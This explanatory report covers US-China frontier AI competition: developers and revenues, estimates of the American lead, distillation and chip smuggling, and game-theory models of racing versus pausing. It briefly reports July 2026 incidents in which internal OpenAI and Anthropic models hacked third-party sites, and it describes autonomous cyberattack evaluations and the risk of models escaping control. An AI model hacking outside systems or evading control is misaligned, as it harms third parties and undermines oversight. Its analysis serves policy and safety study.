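# Race dynamics between American and Chinese AI developers, and how a US lead affects pausing and disclosure

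## The developers, and what pausing and disclosing mean

A small number of companies in the United States and China train the world's most capable AI models. Some of these models can do large-scale harm, for instance by breaking into computer systems, and people inside and outside the companies have asked for pauses in development and fuller reports of what the models can do. A common American answer is that competition with China makes this impossible. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at a public event on September 8, 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He is quoted in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a proposal for talks between the two governments from the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Others add that a large American lead would allow US companies to be more cautious, and that a leading Chinese company would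 be less open about dangers. How far these claims are true depends on what is meant by pausing and disclosing, and on which competitor a company fears.

### The companies on each side

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The table lists the main ones, with their annualised revenue (recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) as of September 2026. "Open" means anyone may download the model's weights (the trained parameters that determine its output) and run the model without the developer's help.

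| Developer | Models | Annualised AI revenue | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude | $65 billion | Closed |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT | $40 billion | Best models closed; two smaller ones open since 2025 |
| Google DeepMind (US) | Gemini | No separate figure | Best models closed; smaller Gemma models open |
| Meta (US) | Muse | No separate figure | Muse Spark Open is open; the stronger Muse Wonder is closed |
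| xAI (US) | Grok | No separate figure | Some older models open |
| ByteDance (China) | Doubao, Seed | $4 billion | Main models closed as of 2025; a smaller one open |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen | $2.4 billion | Many open, including Qwen 3.8 27B |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (China) | GLM | $1.8 billion | GLM-5.3 Flash open |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi | About $1 billion | Kimi K3 open, with licence conditions |
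| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek | About $1 billion | V4 Pro open |
| MiniMax (China) | MiniMax | $0.8 billion | M2 (2025) open |

The revenue figures are rough estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reported by 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. For ByteDance and Alibaba, they mostly cover model access sold to other businesses. Another research firm, Rhodium Group, estimated DeepSeek's revenue at only $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* points out that Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share, which makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison. Even with these caveats, the six Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what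 the two American ones do.

Anthropic and OpenAI depend on subscriptions and on fees for API access, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. They need to keep their models' weights private because this revenue depends on controlling them. Google sells access in the same way, but it and Meta can also pay for models with advertising revenue, which *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes as a structural advantage. xAI now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. Meta is the only large American developer that has recently moved back toward open weights. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the model's release on October 15. By then, Meta had a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, that it wanted to keep proprietary, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

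Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights and charge far less than foreign competitors, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. Publishing the weights lets other companies compete with the developer to sell the same model, as happened to Zhipu. On August 26, 2026, Zhipu put GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and published its weights. A day later, 12 other companies were selling the model there. By September 15 there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Zhipu, and Zhipu's share of the model's OpenRouter traffic had dropped from 88% to 22%.

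So the Chinese companies look for money elsewhere. Alibaba rents out cloud computers for running open models. ByteDance sells advertising to the makers of AI-generated short dramas. MiniMax drew 71% of its revenue from consumer apps around the time of its January 2026 stock listing, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). Moonshot sells subscriptions and API access, and its licence for Kimi K3 requires any hosting business with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate commercial deal. State-owned funds and related institutions also supplied about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, according to a Rhodium estimate reported in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

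The difference in business models affects safety as well as profit. A company that sells access to a closed model can switch the model off, but nobody can recall GLM-5.3 Flash from 26 competitors and an unknown number of private computers.

### Dangerous capabilities and leads

A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as finding software weaknesses, helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked third-party sites. A dangerous capability can also exist without an incident, since a model may have the skill for months before anyone misuses it or the developer discovers it.

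A lead is how many months of progress one developer or country is ahead of another. If an American model reaches some level of ability in January and the first Chinese model reaches it in July, the lead at that level was six months. A lead is therefore hard to measure until the follower reaches the same level, when it becomes easy. It also varies by ability. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) recounts that in May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best public American ones on key benchmarks. Axios took this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. It may be, but benchmark scores and hacking skill are different measures, so Amodei's estimate and Moonshot's results could both be right.

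*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) draws on the writings of people who think a lead of a few months could matter greatly, and calls their view the dominance doctrine. They expect AI systems to become able to do most of the work of AI research. Progress would then speed up because it would no longer depend on human researchers, and whoever had the best system would improve it fastest, so even a small lead would keep growing. The leader would eventually gain a military superiority that nobody could challenge. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay series *Situational Awareness* is a main text of this school, thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". On this view, a three-month pause could be enough to lose the race permanently.

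The doctrine rests on the assumption that the leader can control what it has built. Amadori and colleagues contrast it with the view that humans will lose control of such systems, in which case being first gains the leader nothing. They also describe a more modest expectation, that AI will take over much human work without giving any country a decisive military edge. On that view, a company that pauses would lose customers and some growth, which it might reasonably accept. The pressure to race thus depends partly on which outcome the competitors expect.

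### Four things called a pause

A developer can pause a training run, which stops the model from improving until work resumes. OpenAI and Anthropic did this after the July incidents and had largely restarted by September, once they had strengthened their internal safeguards. During a pause, the company can use its chips for safety research or to serve customers, but it loses time to competitors that keep developing their models.

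A company can also stop one kind of training, such as training models to break into computer systems or to carry out AI research, and continue the rest. This gives up less than stopping all training, but the kinds of training are hard to separate because a model that gets better at writing software will probably also get better at finding flaws in it.

A developer can also finish a model and withhold it from the public, wholly or in part. In 2026 the US government caused models to be withheld. It applied export controls (best known for limiting sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China) to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and it got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Withholding a model costs the developer revenue but need not slow its progress, because it can still use the model internally, even to build the next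 one. For the same reason, withholding does little about a model that misbehaves before release, as the models in the July incidents did.

Pacing means slowing the rate at which models improve, without stopping, so that safety work can keep up. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to back international pacing efforts. The letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed, did not specify how pacing would work. By mid-September 2026, the leaders of both companies had made their own commitments. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses these commitments.

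If Bessent's "we can't pause" referred to training runs, it was already wrong when he said it, since two American companies had paused that summer. If he meant a stop of six months or a year, he may be right, and a pause of a few weeks in July is no evidence either way. A competitor can easily check whether a model is on sale, but hardly anyone outside a company can see whether a training run has stopped. This is presumably why Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" and did not simply promise to slow down.

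### Who hears a disclosure

Disclosure means telling someone outside the company about a model's abilities, risks or incidents. The most familiar kind is disclosure to the public, which developers make through system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is published with a model and reports how the company tested it and what risks it found. A safety framework is a written policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Competitors in Beijing and San Francisco can also read anything a developer makes public.

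Developers can also disclose information to governments in private. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" for American frontier models. The administration has not published its terms, and the Center for American Progress says it amounts to a secret licensing system. A third audience is outside evaluators, who test a model or audit a company under an agreement about what they may repeat. An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

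The last audience for disclosure is the rivals. Before the September talks, US officials suggested that American and Chinese developers share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The think tank wanted to go further and open the talks with a technical briefing for the Chinese side on an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Competition with China gives a company a reason to keep some details from the public, especially methods that others could copy. But unless the company expects a leak, competition is a poor reason to hide a dangerous capability from the US government or from an evaluator bound by confidentiality.

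The word "open" blurs the difference between publishing a model's weights and disclosure. A company can publish the weights and say almost nothing about the model's dangers. Outsiders can then run their own tests, which is very valuable, but they still do not learn what the developer found in its own tests, what went wrong during training, or what its unreleased models can do. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that even the training data and code usually stay private, and Scientific American makes the same point about a model's development history.

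### Three claims, and what would test them

The argument about China comes apart into three claims, and a person can accept one without the others.

1. Competition with China discourages American developers from pausing and from disclosing.
2. A larger American lead weakens that pressure.
3. A Chinese developer in front would reveal less about dangers than American developers do.

A company rule that lifts a pause when rivals go ahead would be good evidence that competition discourages caution. So would a record of a developer cutting tests short because a Chinese release was near. Pauses and candid reports made under full Chinese competition count against the claim, and so does withholding information from people through whom it could not reach China. Executives' public statements are weaker evidence, since a company that wants lighter rules will mention China whether or not China affects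 its decisions. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked Washington in August 2026 to remove "hurdles" for American open models so that they could compete with foreign ones. Nolan (2026) noted in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta's recent models had also fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The claim about a larger lead is a prediction about how companies would use extra time. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, as summarised in Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. A lead would let them do both if they used it that way. The claim would be stronger if developers tested for longer and released later when China was far behind, and weaker if they moved just as fast or if a bigger lead made them keener to finish the race. Individual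 companies also decide how to use a national lead, and Anthropic could be eight months ahead of every Chinese developer but only two weeks ahead of OpenAI.

No Chinese company has yet led the field as a whole, so the claim about Chinese secrecy has to rest on how Chinese developers behave as followers and on what their government demands of them. The claim is stronger if they publish fewer safety tests and incident reports than Americans do for models of similar ability, and weaker if their reporting is equal or better. Their open weights are weaker evidence against the claim than they look, because weights are not safety reports and because a follower gives its model away to win users and may stop once it has something that nobody else can sell. Meta, an American company, released the weights of Muse Spark but kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed.

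### The race at home

American developers also race one another, which would give them reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry. Much of the haste that people attribute to China could come from this domestic competition. Anthropic and OpenAI take 89% of the revenue of the 34 leading AI startups, and Anthropic recently overtook OpenAI, largely because of its coding tools, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. The two also spend over $30 billion a year more than they earn. If either stopped selling its best model for three months, many of its customers would switch to the other before they turned to China's Moonshot. Meta has also cut prices, openly aiming to reduce its competitors' margins.

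When a single American company pauses, it loses ground first to its American competitors, and China is at most an extra reason not to pause. If all American developers paused together, under a law or an agreement, they would lose ground only to foreign ones. Citing China is therefore much more convincing as an objection to a joint American pause than as an excuse for one company's haste. Bessent's "we" fits a joint pause. An executive who cites China to explain why a release could not wait another month for testing is usually talking about a pause by one company.

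The timing of decisions is a second way to check whether Chinese competition drives American haste. If it does, American companies should shorten their tests more after a strong release from DeepSeek or Moonshot than after one from a Californian rival. Chinese developers also face competition both at home and abroad. Their home market has become more crowded, and Osawa reports in *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry are now training their own language models. An American slowdown would not end that domestic competition.

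## How large the American lead is, and what shrinks it

In 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly four to seven months behind the best American ones. Several groups reached estimates in that range using different methods. The gap varies by skill, and part of it comes from models that no one outside their developers has used.

### Turning test scores into months

Most tests of AI models wear out quickly, because new models soon score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical method that joins many tests into one scale, so that it can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope a, which is how sharply scores rise as models improve. The model's expected score on the test is

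score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. The method picks the values of C, D and a that best fit all the observed scores.

One pair of models shows how the index yields a lag. Google DeepMind released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and Epoch AI scored it at 144.0. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking matched it on July 25, with 145.3, so the American lead at that level was four months. The margins of error overlap heavily (142 to 146 for Gemini, 142 to 148 for Qwen), so the true crossing could have come earlier or later. The lead also depends on which score is used for the comparison. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8. Three leading Chinese models from that autumn, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, all scored about 145. On those scores, the lead at o3's level had passed seven months by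 December and was still growing.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. For 2026, it compared open-weight models with closed ones instead, and found that the best open-weight models were the equivalent of four months behind the best closed ones. This comes close to a national comparison because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but it leaves out closed Chinese models.

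The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, set off a new argument about the gap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the independent commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3. That score placed it between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, estimated the gap at three to five months, down from six to nine months, a figure that had been debated.

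These figures measure how long ago an American company last had a model this good. Estimating how long a rival will take to acquire a dangerous new capability requires a forecast. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its April 2026 release. That is about twice the gap measured by looking back, though a single strong Chinese release could prove the forecast wrong.

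### What government testers found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. It compares them with American models on a scale much like Epoch AI's. Its most detailed recent report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), covers the model that Zhipu released in June. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used short tasks that each test one skill, and "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI ran new ranges for *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

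| Tester and skill | Chinese model | American model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, long attacks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
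| AISI, long attacks on new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months |

CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China's, but Britain's AISI got similar results, which makes CAISI's more credible. AISI had measured a gap in hacking of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the American lead has shrunk since then.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, and it looked much weaker at cyberattacks than its general scores suggested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable American models turned about 20 of the flaws into attacks that could run any code on the target, while K3 turned none. On a simulated network with a 32-step attack path, K3 reached step 17 on average and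 the best American models reached 28.5. So Amodei's May estimate that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities was still plausible after K3 came out.

By December, the estimate looked too high. On one of the new ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). But the American frontier had also advanced, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already beaten the hardest range, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete. None of the networks had human defenders, so the tests are better evidence of how the models rank than of what they could do to a well-protected company.

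### Why the visible gap can mislead

Developers can train for the public tests they know customers look at. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI checked this with a private test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, and GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a well-known public coding test, against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 42% against 78% on the private one. The private test being harder may explain some of the difference, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

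The choice of tests affects how large the lead appears, even when nobody trains for the tests. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. None of the 35 covered hacking or biology, and 24 covered vision or multi-step computer tasks. On an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to computer tasks and short coding problems, the commentator scaling01 found K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. The commentator noted that K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. K3 was also at the frontier in designing web pages and in writing fast code for AI chips, a skill that speeds up AI research.

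Percentage gaps in performance are a worse measure of the American lead than months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% by October. A small percentage gap on an easy test is weak evidence of a small lead. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one school mathematics competition and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, although CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall.

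The largest error in estimates of the lead probably comes from models that nobody outside a company can test. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before selected partners got it. In December Anthropic published charts with three more internal models, from August, September and November, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but American companies held back some of their strongest systems in 2026, partly because of the government restrictions on Mythos and Fable. scaling01 thought that the American companies' longer safety testing could hide another month of progress. So a leader that delays a release out of caution looks less far ahead than it is.

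### Counting chips

Comparing computing power measures the lead differently, by what each side has to build with. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on May 14, cites an estimate based on the product plans of Nvidia and Huawei. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, is projected to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The paper also cites a study in which the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls.

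The 4% figure measures how much China depends on foreign hardware, but it is a poor guide to how much hardware its developers can use. Chinese companies train models on American chips as well as Huawei's, and American companies have sources besides Nvidia, since Google and Amazon make their own chips. The elevenfold figure is more relevant, but it describes a future with stricter rules. Neither ratio can be converted into a lag in months unless one also knows how much a developer can do with each chip.

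### How a follower closes the gap

The dispute between the two countries' developers has centred on distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. This can pass on part of the stronger model's ability at low cost. Anthropic says that Chinese companies opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models in bulk, and it calls this "systematic industrial espionage". OpenAI, Google and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, have also condemned the practice. The White House science office issued a memo about it, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill.

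Only the American companies can see the account records, so outsiders have to rely on them for the most direct evidence. Anthropic also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which Chinese developers depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut. In 2025, DeepSeek answered an earlier accusation by telling the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that its R1 model had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. That denial covers only R1 and came before the 2026 charges.

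It is clearer that distillation happens than how much it helps. scaling01 noticed that the best Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. Large-scale copying could explain this, but so could training aimed at that index, or the fact that it is easier to follow once someone else has shown what works. K3 came out only 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5, which left little time to learn from that model. Distillation also requires computing power, as Anthropic concedes, and access to the stronger model. A company that keeps its best model internal therefore protects its lead from this kind of copying, even if it has other reasons for doing so.

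Chinese developers also get chips that American rules were meant to deny them. Anthropic's paper notes that US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. A simpler route is to rent chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites. This was legal because the export rules covered chip sales but not remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

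Chinese developers can use published research without smuggling anything. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in the United States in the third quarter of 2024. DeepSeek released its own, R1, in January 2025, ahead of many American companies. Even a bare announcement helps a follower, because it shows that an approach works and is worth the money. Interconnects similarly describes K3 as the result of a Chinese company carrying out known methods well on a large scale.

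Theft of a model's weights would be the most abrupt way to lose a lead, because the thief could immediately use a complete copy, even of a model the owner had never released. But Anthropic's explanation of how Chinese developers have kept up cites chips and the misuse of American models, and does not mention stolen weights. Since the company is arguing for tougher measures, it would have had good reason to mention theft if it knew of a case. For now, theft is better treated as a risk to a future lead than as an explanation of the present gap.

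### Anthropic's plan for a longer lead

Anthropic thinks the United States could extend its lead over China from several months to one or two years by 2028. *2028* describes two futures. In one, Washington stops the smuggling and overseas renting of chips, restricts chip-making tools further and deters distillation, and China does not get the equivalent of a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington leaves these gaps open and Chinese models stay a few months behind. Anthropic prefers a long lead because a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without careful testing, and because it expects safety talks with China to go better if the United States is well ahead.

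The case for chip controls is fairly strong where it concerns China's current shortage of computing power. Chinese executives name that shortage as a main constraint and blame the controls for it. China also has no access to the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, and cannot mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. But Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones and would profit from the policies it recommends.

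Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, mainly for its deadline. Anthropic expects AI that can transform economies and armies by 2028, but Ding has since 2017 heard people say that such systems are two years away. He also doubts that armies could put new abilities to use in weeks. His research found that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to spread through economies and armed forces, and that China has been slower than the United States at spreading new technology. For example, the share of Chinese businesses that use cloud computing is half the American share.

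The case for export controls depends on how soon AI shifts national power. The controls also push China to build its own chip industry, which matters little if the decisive years are 2026 to 2028. If the shift takes a decade or more, China has time to build that industry, and America may have given up its leverage for a short-lived advantage. Ding adds that tighter chip controls would make cooperation on safety harder, which he thinks Anthropic should have acknowledged. On distillation, he warns that Anthropic's broad wording could hurt American developers, and he questions whether a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books should be making the complaint.

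Ding is persuasive about factories and armies, but less so about hacking. An attacker doesn't need to reorganise an economy to use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download and which completed AISI's simulated attacks for about $42 each. A few months' notice of that kind of danger can help the people who repair software. Ding also addressed AI that speeds up its own development, though one reader objected that he barely considered it. His example was an OpenAI team that used AI to write all its code and had to spend every Friday cleaning up the results. Friction in one small team is thin evidence about what later systems will do.

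### Chips or algorithms

Anthropic's plan assumes that chips decide the lead. The May paper states that most gains in AI capability have historically come from using more computing power. But in December the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for getting more out of the same chips, had dominated capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

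Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published his company's record of pretraining loss in November. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on levels of loss they would not pass until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's record in return. Pretraining loss shows progress in unreleased models, but it does not cover the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

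Epoch AI's data on Chinese models fits Kaplan's finding. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later, took about 4 × 10^24. Grok 4's training run was over 100 times larger, yet the model scored only 2.4 points higher on the ECI. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Moonshot may have had help from distillation. Even so, if the size of the training run mattered most, the gap in scores should have been larger.

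By a rough calculation, having 11 times China's computing power would by itself give America a lead of about 16 months. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If both sides started with the same algorithms, a Chinese developer whose supply of chips never grew would catch up with today's American model once its algorithms were 11 times as efficient, which would take log 11 / log 6 = 1.34 years. That is within Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months, but every chip that China adds would shorten the lead.

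Chips can still matter a great deal by speeding up the search for better algorithms. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the May paper makes the same point. Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

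(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

A developer with 11 times the computing power for experiments and the same labour would progress about 2.9 times as fast. If that is roughly right, export controls slow Chinese developers mainly by limiting their experiments, and less by limiting the size of their models.

This advantage lasts only while competitors lack the leader's discoveries. An algorithm can reach a competitor through a paper or a departing employee, so it is harder to contain than a shipment of chips, which customs officers can stop. The more a lead depends on algorithms, the more a company has to lose by revealing how it trains its models.

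## How the size of a lead changes the choice between safety and speed

A lead of four to seven months gives American developers time they could use for testing or for pulling further ahead. Researchers have modeled this choice with game theory, based on what each side gains from winning and what it loses by being careful. In several of these models, a leader takes more care as its lead grows. But a bigger lead can also make the follower more reckless, or make the leader less interested in a joint pause. Each side chooses only once in these models, unlike in work such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where companies respond to each other over time.

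### A leader with a rival close behind

Much of the later work builds on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe win. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

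Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. The follower can win only by setting its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's level is s, the follower would then get just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). So it holds back as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or more simply, s ≤ Δ / e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ / e, up to the maximum of 1.

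With a gap of 0.3 and enmity 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader chose a level of 0.5, the follower could win by dropping its own safety level to just under 0.2, and it would take that risk because it sees the leader's victory as no better than a disaster. With the same gap and enmity 0.4, the leader's safety level rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. The follower could still win by dropping to just under 0.45, but it has no reason to, since the leader's victory is worth 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 to it. At enmity 1, the leader would need a gap of 0.75 to be that safe.

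The gap is a team's lead divided by the time it would save by dropping every precaution. If a company would save ten months, a three-month lead is a gap of 0.3. A six-month lead allows complete safety if precautions take six months, but at enmity 1 it allows very little if they take three years. Armstrong and colleagues do not estimate how much time real developers would save, so nobody can work out a level of safety from the measured American lead alone.

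The model also suggests that the nearest rival matters most, whatever its nationality. The original assumes the same enmity between all teams, but the condition can be extended so that the leader has to keep its safety level below Δ / e for each rival separately. An American company might be eight months ahead of every Chinese developer and two weeks ahead of another American one. The American rival would then limit the leader's safety more than the Chinese developers would, unless enmity between the two American companies were less than a sixteenth of the enmity between the leader and the Chinese developers. When the American rival sets the limit, a longer lead over China would not make the leader any safer.

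More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster. With enmity 1, known capabilities and a maximum capability of 2, the chance is 42% for two teams and 67% for five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. If the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect to be worse off once they reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the thinking work people do.

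Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same settings, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Strong teams that know only their own capability expect to win anyway, so only weak teams take risks. If each team also knows its rival's capability, even a strong leader has to cut its precautions when the rival is close.

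The ranking can change when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with cutting corners. With enmity 0.2 and a maximum capability of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 83% if teams know only their own capability, 52% if they also know each other's and 25% if they know neither. Complete ignorance is always safest in this model. In 2013 it was reasonable to say that AI researchers were close to it, because they did not know how hard the problem was. It is no longer possible, because developers can read each other's test scores and download many of each other's models. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs.

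### When the leader pauses and the follower races

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption. They consider two states that could build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant areas. Each state either pauses, which removes all risk of losing control, or races, which brings a 15% risk if it wins. Four quantities determine what they do:

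- The gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing to a safe rival costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, is measured against the value of a safe victory, which is 1. At C = 4, losing control is four times as bad as winning safely is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, is how unclear it is what building superintelligence would take. When σ is high, the state that is ahead is less sure to win.

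If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ / σ))

A state that races while the other pauses improves its position by 0.15. The game settles into one of four outcomes, depending on the four quantities.

| Outcome | Leader | Follower | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both fear losing control more than losing the race |
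| Trust | Does what it expects the follower to do | Does what it expects the leader to do | Both would rather pause together, but neither wants to pause alone |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The leader is well ahead and the follower is less afraid of losing control |
| Preemption | Races | Races | The two are nearly level and neither is very afraid of losing control |

The formulas in Roussel and colleagues show how much a lead changes the choice between racing and pausing. In a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), two level states both race when C, the cost of losing control, is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the Trust outcome, and above 8.9 both pause. With a gap of 0.3, the leader pauses whatever the value of C, and the follower races until C reaches about 3.9.

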